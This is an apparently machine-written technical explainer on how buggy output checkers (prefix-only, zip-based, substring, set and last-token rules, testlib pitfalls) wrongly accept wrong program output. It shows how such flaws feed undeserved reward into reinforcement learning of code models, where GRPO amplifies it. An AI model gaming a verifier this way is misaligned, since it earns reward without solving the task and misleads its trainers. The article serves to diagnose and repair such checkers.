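# Unread trailing output and prefix-only parsing in checkers for programming problems

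## How printed output becomes a verdict and a reward

A competitive programming problem describes an input and the answer to compute from it. A contestant writes a program that reads the input and prints the answer, and a judging system runs the program to check whether it works. AI developers now use the same problems, and much the same judging software, to train language models to write code. The system runs each program the model writes, and the model receives a reward if the program passes.

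In both settings the outcome depends on a checker, a small program that accepts or rejects the text another program printed. Some buggy checkers stop reading once they have the values they expect, so they never judge the rest of the output. Others search the whole output for the expected answer, or remove so many differences before comparing that they accept wrong text. In a contest, such a bug may let a careless submission through, while in training it rewards the model every time its output breaks the problem's rules in a way the checker misses.

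### Tests, output and verdict

In a small example problem, a program reads a whole number n, at least 2, and must print its smallest prime factor. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the right output for n = 91 is 7.

To judge a program for this problem, the organisers prepare test cases. Each has an input, such as 91, and usually a reference answer, such as 7, from a solution they trust. The judging system starts the program, feeds it the input and captures its standard output, the text stream that ordinary print statements write to. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026), written for judges of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), describes judging the same way, as running the program on some test cases and then checking its output.

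*RefineRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes judging as two functions. An execution function f runs the program on the k-th test input and returns its output. A judgment function g compares that output with the reference answer and returns a status: Accepted, Wrong Answer, Time Limit Exceeded, Memory Limit Exceeded, Compile Error or Runtime Error. The program solves the problem only if it gets Accepted on every private test, meaning those the contestant cannot see. The checker is the part of g that separates Accepted from Wrong Answer. A program that crashes or runs too long fails regardless of what it printed.

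The checker receives only text, not the program itself. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a large set of contest problems with new tests, used separate machines for execution and checking. One machine runs the program on a single input and sends back the output, and another runs the checker on that output. On the test n = 91, a program that finds the factor 7 by trial division and a program that always prints 7 give the second machine the same output.

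Contest organisers also call a checker a special judge or an output validator, among other names. *Problem Package Format*, the specification for problems on the judging platform Kattis, defines an output validator as a program that gets the submission's output, the input file and an answer file, and decides whether the output is correct. In a tutorial on testlib, a widely used C++ library for writing checkers, Zlobober writes that checkers usually take the same three files. An input validator, by contrast, runs before the contest and tests whether the input files obey the limits in the problem statement.

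### Six outputs for n = 91

Judging systems rarely compare output character by character. The default tool in the Kattis format splits both the output and the reference answer into tokens and compares them one by one. A token is a maximal run of non-whitespace characters, so "7 done" has two tokens and a blank line has none. After reading every token, a checker can confirm that it has reached the end of the output, which is called the end-of-file check.

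Six possible outputs for n = 91 cover most of what can go wrong:

| Output | Tokens | Does the problem allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 7, with extra blank lines | 7 | Yes, under the usual rule on whitespace |
| 7 13 | 7, 13 | No: two numbers where the task is to print one |
| 13 7 | 13, 7 | No, for the same reason |
| 7 done | 7, done | No: extra text |
| (nothing) | none | No: no answer |

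The right-hand column follows ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), which tolerate extra whitespace but no other extra output, not even debugging prints. In "7 13" and "7 done", everything after the 7 is trailing output, meaning text other than whitespace that follows a complete answer. "7 13" and "13 7" are multi-candidate outputs, because each gives several possible answers to a question that has only one. Printing "7 13" could be an innocent mistake, since it is the full factorization of 91 and someone who misread the task might well write a program that prints it.

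A checker makes a false accept if it accepts any of the last four outputs, and a false reject if it rejects the 7 with blank lines. Papers on training mostly call these errors false positives and false negatives, and they use "verifier" for the tests and checker that together compute the reward. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) calls any incorrect response that the verifier accepts a "silent false positive".

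### Problems with several right answers

The smallest prime factor of a number is unique, so a checker can simply compare the output with the reference answer. This fails if the task is to print any prime factor of n. For n = 91, both 7 and 13 are correct, but a checker that compares the output with a stored 7 falsely rejects 13. The checker has to read the number and test that it is prime and divides 91. It needs the input as well as the output to do this, which is why the Kattis and testlib conventions supply both. The function g, as Fu and colleagues write it, takes only an output and a reference answer, so it is too narrow for this case.

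Storing every right answer is rarely practical. Wang and colleagues give the example of topological sorting, which means listing the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward. A graph with n nodes can have up to n! such orders, which for 20 nodes is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. They estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have more than one valid answer. *AutoCode* (2025) adds two other kinds of problem that plain text comparison handles badly. When answers are floating-point numbers, the checker must allow a small numerical error, and when the format is flexible, "YES" and "Yes" may both be acceptable.

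Sometimes the checker must also measure how good an answer is. Zlobober's tutorial gives the example of a problem that asks for the heaviest simple path between two nodes of a graph. The checker first verifies that the contestant's path exists and visits no node twice, then adds up its weights and compares the total with that of the jury's path. If the contestant's path is heavier, the checker returns the verdict Fail, which means the jury's answer was wrong.

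Evaluators can avoid all this by excluding problems that need a special judge. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), a benchmark of 500 problems, does so. A training set built from Codeforces would lose roughly a quarter of its problems that way, so builders of large datasets have a reason to write custom checkers instead. But each custom checker is new code, and its author has to decide afresh how much of the output to read. A default comparison tool is used on thousands of problems, so somebody will probably notice if it skips half the output.

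### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes many programs for each problem, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, give the conventional reward. If r(x, y) is the share of the tests for problem x that program y passes, then

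$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) = 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Details vary: Wang and colleagues paid +1 for a program that passed everything and −1 for any other.

An alternative is to use the pass rate r(x, y) itself as the reward, so that a program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards and found little benefit from the change. With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a single sampled program passed all tests 40.9% of the time after training on pass rates and 40.6% after training on the binary reward. With Qwen3-4B, the binary reward did better, at 46.4% against 44.2%.

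Requiring a perfect score does very little to protect the binary reward from a bad checker. A wrong program needs a false accept on every test, but the same checker runs on all the tests of a problem, so a fault that makes it accept "7 13" for n = 91 will also make it accept "11 13" for n = 143. A program that always prints the full factorization then receives the full reward.

Nothing later in training corrects the mistake. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of programs for one problem and gives each an advantage, which sets how strongly the update pushes that program's probability up or down:

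$$A_i = (r_i - m)/s$$

Here rᵢ is the reward of program i, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid division by zero. Suppose that in a group of eight programs, one is correct, another prints the full factorization and is accepted by a faulty checker, and six fail. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433. The correct program and the wrongly accepted one each get an advantage of +1.73, and the failures each get −0.58.

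If the group contains no correct program, seven of the eight fail and the false accept gets an advantage of +2.65. With a sound checker, all eight would have scored 0, so every advantage would have been 0 and the group would not have affected the policy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. How much a policy can gain in practice depends on which wrong outputs the checker accepts and how often the policy prints them.

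### Unread output, loose comparison and weak tests

Three different defects can end in the same undeserved reward, and each needs its own repair.

Suppose the checker for the smallest-prime-factor problem reads one integer, compares it with 7, and returns its verdict. It accepts "7 13" and "7 done" because it never reads the second token, but it rejects "13 7". This checker is prefix-only, and adding an end-of-file check fixes it.

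Suppose instead that the checker reads every token and accepts if any of them is 7. This any-match checker also accepts "7 13", "7 done" and "13 7". An end-of-file check would not help, because the checker already reads to the end; the fault is in the comparison. Excessive normalization is a similar fault. Normalization removes differences between outputs before they are compared, and every judging system does some of it, such as ignoring blank lines. But a checker that deletes all letters before comparing turns "7 done" into "7" and accepts it.

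A wrong program can pass weak tests even when the checker has no flaws. For example, a program meant to find the smallest prime factor of n might try only 2, 3, 5 and 7, print the first one that divides n, and print n itself if none does. On the inputs 12, 35, 91 and 97 it correctly prints 2, 5, 7 and 97, but on 143 it prints 143 instead of 11. If the test set holds only the first four inputs, the program passes, and no change to the checker would prevent that, but adding 143 to the tests would. More tests would not catch the program that prints full factorizations, because a prefix-only checker reads only the first factor and accepts the output however many tests there are.

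A small experiment by Ray applied the two repairs in turn. It used toy Python tasks and a deliberately buggy verifier that accepted printed text as proof of a correct function and ran only the visible tests. This verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. Requiring the function to return the exact value reduced the number to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. Ray built the wrong programs to trigger known bugs, so these proportions can't be used to estimate rates in real datasets.

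MBPP, a suite that people do train on, provides evidence about weak tests. It contains short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models on MBPP and rescored the rewarded programs with an extended suite of about 105 tests per task. For one model, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extended tests. An audit of all of them confirmed that 47.57% were wrong; the rest included artefacts of the test suites. MBPP tests compare a function's return value and don't check printed text, so trailing output played no part in these results. The wrong programs passed only because the tests covered too little, and each would pass on every attempt because the tests stay the same.

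The survey by Gupta and Joshi counts any reward for an incorrect response as a false positive, whatever defect caused it, so a false-positive rate alone doesn't show what to fix. Reading what an incorrect program printed on each test shows why it passed. If the output is wrong on any test, the checker is at fault, and if it is right on all of them, the tests are too weak.

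## How a checker comes to ignore part of the output

The faults that let "7 13" through each fit in a few lines of code. The Python snippets below judge the running example, in which a program must print the smallest prime factor of 91. They start by splitting the output and the reference answer into tokens:

```python
tokens = output.split()      # "7 13" becomes ["7", "13"]
expected = answer.split()    # "7" becomes ["7"]
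```

For a problem with one right answer, `tokens == expected` is a sound rule. Python compares the lengths of two lists as well as their items, so the rule rejects missing or extra tokens. Problems arise when an author needs more, such as a numerical tolerance or a helpful error message, and writes the comparison by hand.

### Reading the start and accepting

The shortest faulty checker looks at one token:

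```python
accept = tokens[0] == expected[0]
```

Someone who writes a checker knowing that the answer is a single number has little reason to make it read a second one, so the checker parses only a prefix of the output.

In C++, a checker can stop reading even earlier, in the middle of a token. If `x` is an integer, `cin >> x` consumes characters only as long as they fit an integer, so it takes 7 from "7.5" or "7abc" and leaves the rest in the stream.

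Some checkers read one line instead of one token:

```python
accept = output.split("\n")[0].split() == expected
```

A checker that compares only the first line of output with the expected answer, 7, rejects "7 13" because both numbers are on that line. But it accepts the output if the program prints 7 on the first line and 13 on the next. It also wrongly rejects a correct 7 that comes after a blank line.

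When the answer has several tokens, the natural thing to write is a loop:

```python
accept = True
for i in range(len(expected)):
    if tokens[i] != expected[i]:
        accept = False
```

The loop runs once for each token of the reference answer, so it never reads any extra tokens in the output. If the output is too short, `tokens[i]` doesn't exist and the checker crashes.

The effect of a checker crash on the verdict depends on the judging system. Pisek, a tool for preparing contest problems, supports several formats for custom judges. Piskoviste's *Batch checker*, part of Pisek's documentation, recommends against a format in which exit code 1 means a wrong answer, because Python also exits with code 1 after an uncaught exception, so a bug in the judge can look like an ordinary rejection. A later version of the format uses code 42 for a correct output and 43 for a wrong one, which makes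 a crash easy to distinguish from a rejection.

### Pairing the lists with zip

Python has a neat way to write the loop so that it never crashes:

```python
accept = all(a == b for a, b in zip(tokens, expected))
```

`zip` pairs the first items of the two lists, then the second items, and stops when the shorter list runs out. The checker therefore misses both extra tokens in the output and tokens that should be there but aren't. If the reference answer is "2 3 5", the output "2 3" passes. An empty output produces no pairs, and `all` returns true when it has nothing to test, so a program that prints nothing passes every test.

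If the output has m tokens o₁, …, oₘ and the reference answer has k tokens e₁, …, eₖ, the sound rule and the zip rule are

$$\text{sound: } m = k \text{ and } o_i = e_i \text{ for all } i \le k$$

$$\text{zip: } o_i = e_i \text{ for all } i \le \min(m, k)$$

With m = 0, the zip rule requires nothing.

*PEP 618* (Bucher, 2020) proposed a length check for `zip` because zipping lists of different lengths could easily lose data without raising an error. In Python's standard library, for example, a function for evaluating literals turned a malformed dictionary, with one key and no values, into a valid empty dictionary. Bucher counted dozens of other places in the library and its tooling that should use the check. Since Python 3.10, `zip(tokens, expected, strict=True)` raises an error if the lengths differ.

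A checker that uses the strict version still has to catch that error and turn it into a rejection. Python raises it only when the shorter list runs out. On "13 7" the first pair differs, so the checker rejects normally, but on "7 13" the first pair agrees and Python then raises the error.

Checkers can account for leftover items in other ways. FOSSEE's *error messages*, a module of a grading program, pairs lines with `zip_longest`, which fills the gaps in the shorter list with an empty value, so every missing or extra line counts as an error. An example grader in CodeRunner, a system for marking programming exercises, counts the lines first and gives no marks if the answer doesn't have exactly five. The grader splits the text at newline characters, so five correct lines with a newline after the last one count as six and get no marks.

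A length check also has to affect the reward. In an example from Fireworks AI's *Code execution evaluation*, a program should print [1, 2, 3] but prints [1, 2, 3, 4], and it receives a reward of 0.75 as a partial match. In training, this gives a model most of the reward for an answer that a contest judge would reject.

### A zip fault in an evaluation harness

CCFlows' *testing_utils_codeforces.py* runs model-written programs on tests scraped from Codeforces. For a complete test, it compares the number of tokens before pairing them with `zip`, which is sound. But some scraped tests are incomplete and end in three dots, and the code has an option to use them anyway.

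With that option on, the code treats an incomplete test as follows:

1. It removes the last line of the program's output, and passes the program if no lines remain.
2. Otherwise it removes the last token of the reference answer, since the cut may have damaged it.
3. It skips the length comparison and pairs whatever is left with `zip`.

Suppose the input was too long to scrape in full and the right answer is a single number. If a program prints any single line, the checker discards that line and the program passes. A program that prints several lines also passes, because the checker has discarded the reference answer's only token and `zip` has nothing to pair. A program that crashes can also pass if the crash is an end-of-file error or a value error, which the checker allows when the input is cut short.

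A comment beside the loop describes how `zip` treats lists of unequal length, so this was deliberate. The main evaluation function also leaves the option off by default. Still, an incomplete test with a one-number answer can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, and leaving such tests out would lose very little.

### Searching, taking the last token and comparing sets

An any-match checker can be as short as a prefix-only one:

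```python
accept = answer.strip() in output
```

This check accepts any output that contains the character 7, even "97" or "1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9". If the reference answer is empty, as it might be when the program should print nothing, the checker accepts everything, because Python treats the empty string as a substring of every string. Searching the tokens instead, with `expected[0] in tokens`, rejects "97" but still accepts the list of digits.

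GitHub Classroom, a service for setting and marking programming exercises, offers the substring rule as a standard option. GitHub's *Use autograding* lists three comparisons. "Included" passes if the expected output appears anywhere in what the program printed, "Exact" requires identical output, and "Regex" applies a regular expression, a pattern describing a set of strings. "Included" makes sense for a beginner whose program prints "The answer is 7" instead of "7", but it is a poor choice for one-digit answers because it would also accept "17". "Exact" would reject output for a harmless extra blank line. A teacher who wants a rule between these two has to write a regular expression.

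With patterns, the reading rule depends on which function the author calls. Python's documentation distinguishes three:

```python
re.match("7", output)        # at the beginning of the output
re.search("7", output)       # anywhere in the output
re.fullmatch("7", output)    # the output as a whole
```

The call to `re.match` makes a crude prefix-only checker that also accepts 71. The call to `re.search` makes an any-match checker. Only `re.fullmatch` checks the whole output, but it wrongly rejects a 7 followed by a newline unless the pattern allows whitespace, as `\s*7\s*` does.

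Checker authors sometimes use the anchors `^` and `$`, which normally match the start and end of the text, to make a search pattern match the whole output. In Python's multiline mode, they also match at the start and end of every line, so a search for `^7$` accepts any output with a line that is exactly 7.

Another common rule is to keep the last token:

```python
accept = tokens[-1] == expected[-1]
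```

A checker that reads only the end of the output has the reverse of the prefix-only fault. If the expected answer is 7, it accepts "13 7" and rejects "7 13". The habit probably comes from grading text in which the answer follows some working. Oumi, a library for training language models, has a reward for a number puzzle in which the model must build an equation. The code keeps the last line of the model's response and takes the last tagged answer on it. That is reasonable for a response that contains reasoning, but a contest program shouldn't print any. The code can also fail on model responses, because if one ends with a newline, its last line is empty and the code finds no answer.

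For problems in which the order of the items doesn't matter, authors often compare sets:

```python
accept = set(tokens) == set(expected)
```

A set discards repeats as well as order, so "7 7 7" passes. If the task were to print every prime factor of 12 with repeats, the right output would be "2 2 3", but this checker would also accept "2 3". Testing for a subset is worse, because `set(expected) <= set(tokens)` accepts any output that contains the answer, and `set(tokens) <= set(expected)` accepts an empty output. Comparing `sorted(tokens)` with `sorted(expected)` ignores order but keeps repeats. Pisek's built-in shuffle checker accepts the reference tokens in any order.

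### The rules side by side

The table applies these rules to the six outputs for n = 91, with the extra blank lines placed after the 7. Bold marks a false accept.

| Reading rule | 7 | 7, blank lines | 7 13 | 13 7 | 7 done | (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | accept | accept | **accept** | reject | **accept** | crash |
| First line | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
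| Loop over expected tokens | accept | accept | **accept** | reject | **accept** | crash |
| Pairs from zip | accept | accept | **accept** | reject | **accept** | **accept** |
| Substring or `re.search` | accept | accept | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
| Last token | accept | accept | reject | **accept** | reject | crash |
| Equal sets | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
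| Output a subset of the answer | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | **accept** |
| Equal token lists | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |

If the expected answer is 7, the outputs "7 13" and "13 7" quickly show which part of the output an unfamiliar checker compares. A prefix-only checker accepts only "7 13", a last-token checker accepts only "13 7", and an any-match checker accepts both. An empty output then distinguishes `zip`, which accepts it, from the other prefix-only rules.

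The first-line and equal-sets rules give the right verdict on all six outputs but are still unsound. The first-line rule accepts a 7 with a 13 on the line below, and the equal-sets rule accepts "7 7".

### Answers that begin with a count

The table leaves out one common pattern because the smallest-prime-factor problem doesn't involve it. In many problems, the program prints a number k and then k items. Swift's *Code Training with GRPO* includes such a problem in its training examples. Given several sets of words, the program must choose which words to reverse in each set. For each set, it prints −1 if there is no solution, and otherwise the smallest possible k and the positions of k words. If k is 0, it may leave the line of positions blank or omit it. Any valid choice of words is acceptable.

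The checker can't compare this output with a stored answer, and it can't count lines either, because one of the lines is optional. It has to use k to find out where each answer ends:

```python
k = int(tokens[0])
items = tokens[1:1 + k]
accept = all(is_valid(x) for x in items)
```

The checker does not read past the last item it expects. When one output holds answers to several cases, as in the Swift problem, the checker ignores extra output only after the final answer. If a program prints an extra number after an earlier answer, the checker reads that number as the next case's count, and the rest of the output will most likely fail.

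The program under test also chooses the count, which is a separate weakness. If k is 0, the checker has no items to test, so the output passes that check automatically. Zlobober points out that a loop from 0 to k treats k = −5 like k = 0, so the checker accepts a list of length −5. The suggested fix in testlib is to read the count with `readInt(0, n)`, which rejects values outside that range.

A range check isn't enough when the problem fixes k or, as in the Swift problem, asks for the smallest k. A checker that tests only whether the positions are valid and distinct would accept a program that prints 0 for every set. A sound checker also carries out the reversals, tests the result, and compares k with the reference count.

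### Who performs the end-of-file check

The libraries that authors build on differ in how much of this they take care of. The testlib distribution includes a ready-made checker, wcmp, that compares two files token by token. In outline:

```cpp
while (!ans.seekEof() && !ouf.seekEof()) {
    // read one token from each file; reject if they differ
}
// accept only if both files have ended
```

Here `ans` is the reference answer and `ouf` is the contestant's output. `seekEof()` skips whitespace and then checks whether the file has ended, so blank lines don't affect the result.

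The loop alone follows the zip rule. It stops as soon as either file runs out, so it doesn't run at all on an empty output. wcmp is sound because, after the loop, it checks both files for leftover tokens. For "7 13", the loop compares the two 7s and stops, then wcmp finds the 13 and rejects the output for extra tokens. For an empty output, wcmp finds an unread 7 in the reference answer and rejects the output for ending too soon. Testlib also checks for leftover output automatically when a checker accepts, but that would not catch a missing token.

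The Kattis format has a C++ helper file for custom checkers, validate.h, and it leaves the whole matter to the author. It opens the files and provides functions for reporting a verdict. The function `accept()` consists of a single statement, which ends the program with exit code 42. A checker for the running example might look like this:

```cpp
init_io(argc, argv);
int want = 0, got = 0;
judge_ans >> want;
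author_out >> got;
if (got != want) wrong_answer("expected %d", want);
accept();
```

This checker accepts "7 13" and "7 done" because it exits without reading the rest of the stream. It also doesn't stop when a read fails, because `author_out` is an ordinary C++ input stream. If the output is empty, `got` stays at 0, so the checker would accept a program that printed nothing when the right answer was 0.

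Both repairs are short:

```cpp
std::string extra;
if (!(author_out >> got)) wrong_answer("no integer found");
if (got != want) wrong_answer("expected %d", want);
if (author_out >> extra) wrong_answer("trailing output");
accept();
```

Reading a string skips whitespace, so the last test ignores blank lines and fires only if a token remains. It also catches the ".5" left over when the checker reads an integer from "7.5".

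A problem package can use either Kattis's default validator or custom ones, but not both, so an author who needs custom code for one feature also loses the default validator's ready-made comparison. A package can include several custom validators, and a submission must satisfy all of them, so an author could put the format rules, including the end-of-file check, in a small separate validator and reuse it.

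### Two judges that read everything and count nothing

The Pisek documentation contains two example judges for a task that gives N and K and asks for N positive integers that sum to K. One judge follows the cms-batch format and the other follows opendata-v2. Both read the first line of the output as a list of integers, reject the output if more lines follow, and reject any integer that isn't positive. A list that sums to exactly K earns full points, and any other sum of at least K/2 earns half.

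Both judges read N from the input file, but neither uses it again. The table shows the consequences for N = 2 and K = 5.

| Output | Does the task allow it? | cms-batch judge | opendata-v2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 3 | Yes | full points | full points |
| 2 3, then a blank line | Yes, under the usual rule on whitespace | full points | reject |
| 2 3, then "done" on a new line | No: extra text | reject | reject |
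| 1 1 1 1 1 | No: five integers | full points | full points |
| 5 | No: one integer | full points | full points |
| 50 50 | No: the sum is 100 | half points | half points |

The output "5" is the most damaging because a program that ignores N and prints K earns full points on every test. The missing check is one line, `if len(numbers) != n`, and in both judges it belongs directly under a comment reminding authors to check all the constraints.

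The half points for "50 50" have a different cause. Judging by the messages in the code, the numbers are amounts of sand, and the partial score is for using at least half the available sand. But the condition has no upper limit, so a program can use twenty times that supply and still earn half the points.

The judges treat the blank line differently because they test for the end of the output in different ways. The cms-batch judge reads everything after the first line, strips the whitespace and rejects the output if any text remains. The opendata-v2 judge tries to read a second line and rejects the output if the read succeeds, even if the line is empty, so it would falsely reject a correct program for a stray newline.

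The cms-batch judge also has an error handler meant to catch output that ends too early, but it never runs because Python's `readline()` returns an empty string at the end of a file and raises no error. The judge therefore reads an empty output as an empty list, and rejects it only because its sum, 0, is less than K/2.

Pisek's judges check for the end of the file, but "1 1 1 1 1" passes that check because all five integers are on the line that the judges read. Without the check, "done" on a second line would also pass. A checker that takes as many items as it finds also needs to check the count. A judge that reads exactly N integers and then tests for the end of the file does both. With N = 2, it rejects "5" when the second read fails, and "1 1 1 1 1" when it finds a third integer.

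## What testlib checks automatically and what it leaves to the author

A checker that reads one integer, compares it with the reference answer and accepts is prefix-only in the Kattis format. The same steps are sound in testlib because the library checks for leftover output whenever a checker accepts.

Testlib began as a Pascal library. Mike Mirzayanov wrote the modern C++ version, a single header file (testlib.h) that problem setters use to write checkers, input validators, interactors and test generators. According to his introduction on Codeforces, contests prepared with testlib include ICPC regional contests, the International Olympiad in Informatics and all Codeforces rounds.

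### Three streams

A testlib checker opens three files as streams: `inf` is the test input, `ouf` is the contestant's output and `ans` is the reference answer. A complete checker for the smallest prime factor looks like this:

```cpp
#include "testlib.h"

int main(int argc, char* argv[]) {
    registerTestlibCmd(argc, argv);
    int want = ans.readInt();
    int got = ouf.readInt();
    if (got != want) quitf(_wa, "expected %d, found %d", want, got);
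    quitf(_ok, "the factor is %d", got);
}
```

Unlike `cin`, `readInt` reads a whole token before converting it, so "7.5" and "7abc" are format errors. An empty output is a format error too, so the author needn't test whether the read succeeded.

The verdict for a failed read depends on the stream. If `ouf`, the contestant's output, contains "abc" where the checker expects an integer, the checker rejects it. The same error in `ans` gives the verdict Fail, which means the organisers' own files need attention.

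### From quitf(_ok) to a rejection

The function `quitf` formats the message and passes it, with the verdict, to the `quit` function of the stream `ouf`. The important part of `quit` comes down to three lines:

```cpp
bool accepting = result == _ok || result == _points || result >= _partially;
if (accepting && testlibMode != _interactor && !ouf.seekEof())
    quit(_dirt, "Extra information in the output file");
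```

The first line covers full acceptance, a score in points and a partially correct answer. For the output "7 13", the checker above goes through these steps:

1. `readInt` takes the 7 and stops just after it. The values match, so the checker calls `quitf(_ok)`.
2. `quit` finds an accepting verdict and calls `ouf.seekEof()`, which skips the space, reaches the 1 of "13" and returns false.
3. `quit` calls itself with the verdict `_dirt`. This isn't an accepting verdict, so the second call doesn't repeat the test.
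4. The second call prints "wrong output format" and the message about extra information, changes `_dirt` to an ordinary presentation error, and ends the program.

The author's own message, that the factor is 7, never appears.

The whitespace that `seekEof` skips consists of spaces, tabs, newlines and carriage returns. Any other character counts as leftover output.

Because the end-of-file check is inside `quit`, it covers every point where a checker can accept. Many problems ask for −1 if no solution exists, and their checkers often accept as soon as they read −1 from both files. An author who wrote the check by hand at the bottom of the program could easily miss that early exit.

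A testlib checker that calls `quitf(_ok)` without reading `ouf` rejects every output that contains a token, because the token is left unread, and accepts only empty or blank output. Somebody will notice an unfinished checker of this kind because it rejects correct programs, whereas an unfinished Kattis checker that calls `accept()` without reading the output accepts everything.

### Verdicts and exit codes

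Two of testlib's ready-made checkers, wcmp for tokens and ncmp for 64-bit integers, look for extra values themselves and return "wrong answer" before the automatic test can run. According to the library's changelog, they now return this verdict if the answer is a prefix or suffix of the output. The entry doesn't describe their earlier behavior, so it isn't evidence that they ever accepted such output. They may well have returned a format error, as `quit` does for leftover output. Contestants on Codeforces would hardly see the difference because, as Zlobober notes, the site is replacing presentation errors with wrong answers.

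The difference can matter to a program that reads the checker's exit code. By default, testlib exits with 0 for acceptance, 1 for a wrong answer, 2 for a format error, 3 for Fail and 7 for a score in points. A training system that treated only code 1 as a failure would reward "7 13" even though the checker had rejected it.

Treating only code 0 as a success is much safer, but a partial verdict can still pass as full acceptance. The exit code for a partially correct answer is the score plus a base value, which is 0 by default. The verdict `_pc(0)`, which means no points in Zlobober's table, therefore also exits with code 0. Compiling the checker with the `TESTSYS` option raises the base to 50. Testlib can also write an XML result file, which gives the two verdicts different names.

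### Why validators need readEof and checkers don't

A common belief is that every testlib checker must end with a call to `readEof`. The rule exists, but it applies to input validators. Testlib enforces it with a guard, a global object whose destructor runs as the program ends:

| Program | What the guard requires | Message if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | a call to `quit` or a related function | "Checker must end with quit or quitf call." |
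| Input validator | a successful `inf.readEof()` | "Validator must end with readEof call." |
| Interactor | nothing | none |

The rules differ because the programs accept in different ways. A checker accepts by calling `quit`, which can test for leftover text. A validator accepts by returning normally from `main`, so it has no such call, and its author has to write the test. For an input file that contains one number, the main part of a validator might be:

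```cpp
registerValidation(argc, argv);
inf.readInt(2, 1000000000);
inf.readEoln();
inf.readEof();
```

In testlib's source, a call to `quit` also satisfies a validator's guard. In a validator, `quit` turns every verdict, even `_ok`, into Fail, so calling it cannot make a file pass. The exception only stops the guard from reporting a second error after the validator has already rejected the file.

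The guard also produces a Fail verdict when a checker's `main` returns 0 without calling `quit`. If the author has switched the guard off with `disableFinalizeGuard()`, the exit code of 0 means the output is accepted, even though nothing has tested for leftover output.

### Why readEof is the wrong call in a checker

Adding `ouf.readEof()` to a checker as a precaution usually makes it worse. Testlib has three calls that test for the end of a file:

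| Call | Skips whitespace first? | If text remains |
|---|---|---|
| `eof()` | No | returns false |
| `seekEof()` | Yes | returns false |
| `readEof()` | No | ends the program with "Expected EOF" |

Most programs print a newline after their answer. After `readInt` reads the 7, the newline is still in the stream, so `readEof` rejects a correct output. An author who wants a checker to test explicitly for trailing output should use `seekEof`.

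This strictness is useful in a validator. Contestants write their own input code, sometimes in languages where a stray space or missing newline causes trouble, so the test files have to follow the stated format exactly. `registerValidation` puts `inf` into strict mode, in which the reading functions don't skip whitespace. A stray space before a number is an error, and `readInts` requires exactly one space between values. A validator that reads the last number but not the newline after it fails at `readEof`. This is probably what happened to a reader who asked about the message "Expected EOF (stdin, line 1)" under Zlobober's tutorial.

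Checkers read `ouf` in non-strict mode, in which the functions that read numbers and tokens skip leading whitespace. OI Wiki's *Checker*, a Chinese guide to testlib, notes that a checker comparing integers therefore works the same whether the contestant printed them on one line or several.

### Checkers that leave nothing to find

The automatic test sees only what remains unread in `ouf`. If the author's code has already consumed the whole output, `seekEof` returns true however badly that code judged it. This testlib checker has the any-match fault:

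```cpp
std::string want = ans.readToken();
bool found = false;
while (!ouf.seekEof())
    if (ouf.readToken() == want) found = true;
if (found) quitf(_ok, "found the answer");
quitf(_wa, "answer not found");
```

The checker accepts "7 13", "13 7" and "7 done". A version that reads each token into the same variable and compares the last one accepts "13 7".

An author can also bring back the prefix-only fault by reading a line and parsing it with other tools:

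```cpp
int got = std::stoi(ouf.readLine());
```

If the output is "7 13", `readLine` removes the whole line from `ouf`, and the C++ function `stoi` converts the 7 and ignores the rest. Nothing remains in the stream, so the output passes. Wrapping the line in a new testlib stream has the same weakness, because `quit` checks only the global `ouf` and doesn't detect text left in the new stream.

The table compares these checkers on the six outputs for n = 91, assuming that every output except the empty one ends with a newline. Bold marks a wrong verdict.

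| Checker | 7 | 7, blank lines | 7 13 | 13 7 | 7 done | (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readInt`, then `quitf` | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| `readInt`, `readEof`, then `quitf` | **reject** | **reject** | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| `quitf(_ok)` without reading | **reject** | **reject** | reject | reject | reject | **accept** |
| Any token matches | accept | accept | **accept** | **accept** | **accept** | reject |
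| Last token matches | accept | accept | reject | **accept** | reject | reject |
| `stoi` on the first line | accept | accept | **accept** | reject | **accept** | crash |

The shortest correct testlib checker, which is also the simplest to write, reads exactly the values the problem asks for and leaves the check for unread trailing output to `quit`. This is true whether a person or a language model writes the checker.

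### Missing values

`quit` doesn't test whether the checker has read all of `ans`, so a checker can still accept an output that stops too early:

```cpp
while (!ouf.seekEof())
    if (ouf.readToken() != ans.readToken())
        quitf(_wa, "tokens differ");
quitf(_ok, "all tokens match");
```

Like the `zip` rule, this checker accepts "2 3" when the answer is "2 3 5", and it accepts an empty output for any answer. The loop runs until the contestant's output ends, so nothing is ever left unread in `ouf`.

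Extra tokens produce a misleading verdict instead. If the contestant prints "7 13" and the answer is 7, the second pass tries to read a token from `ans`, which has already ended. Because the failed read is on `ans`, the checker returns Fail, which indicates a fault in the organisers' files even though the mistake is the contestant's.

Looping until the reference answer ends fixes both faults. With `while (!ans.seekEof())`, an output that is too short makes `ouf.readToken()` fail with a format error, and `quit` catches any extra tokens. But this works only for problems with one right answer. If the problem accepts any valid list, the author still has to work out how many items it should have.

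### Text after the final answer in interactive problems

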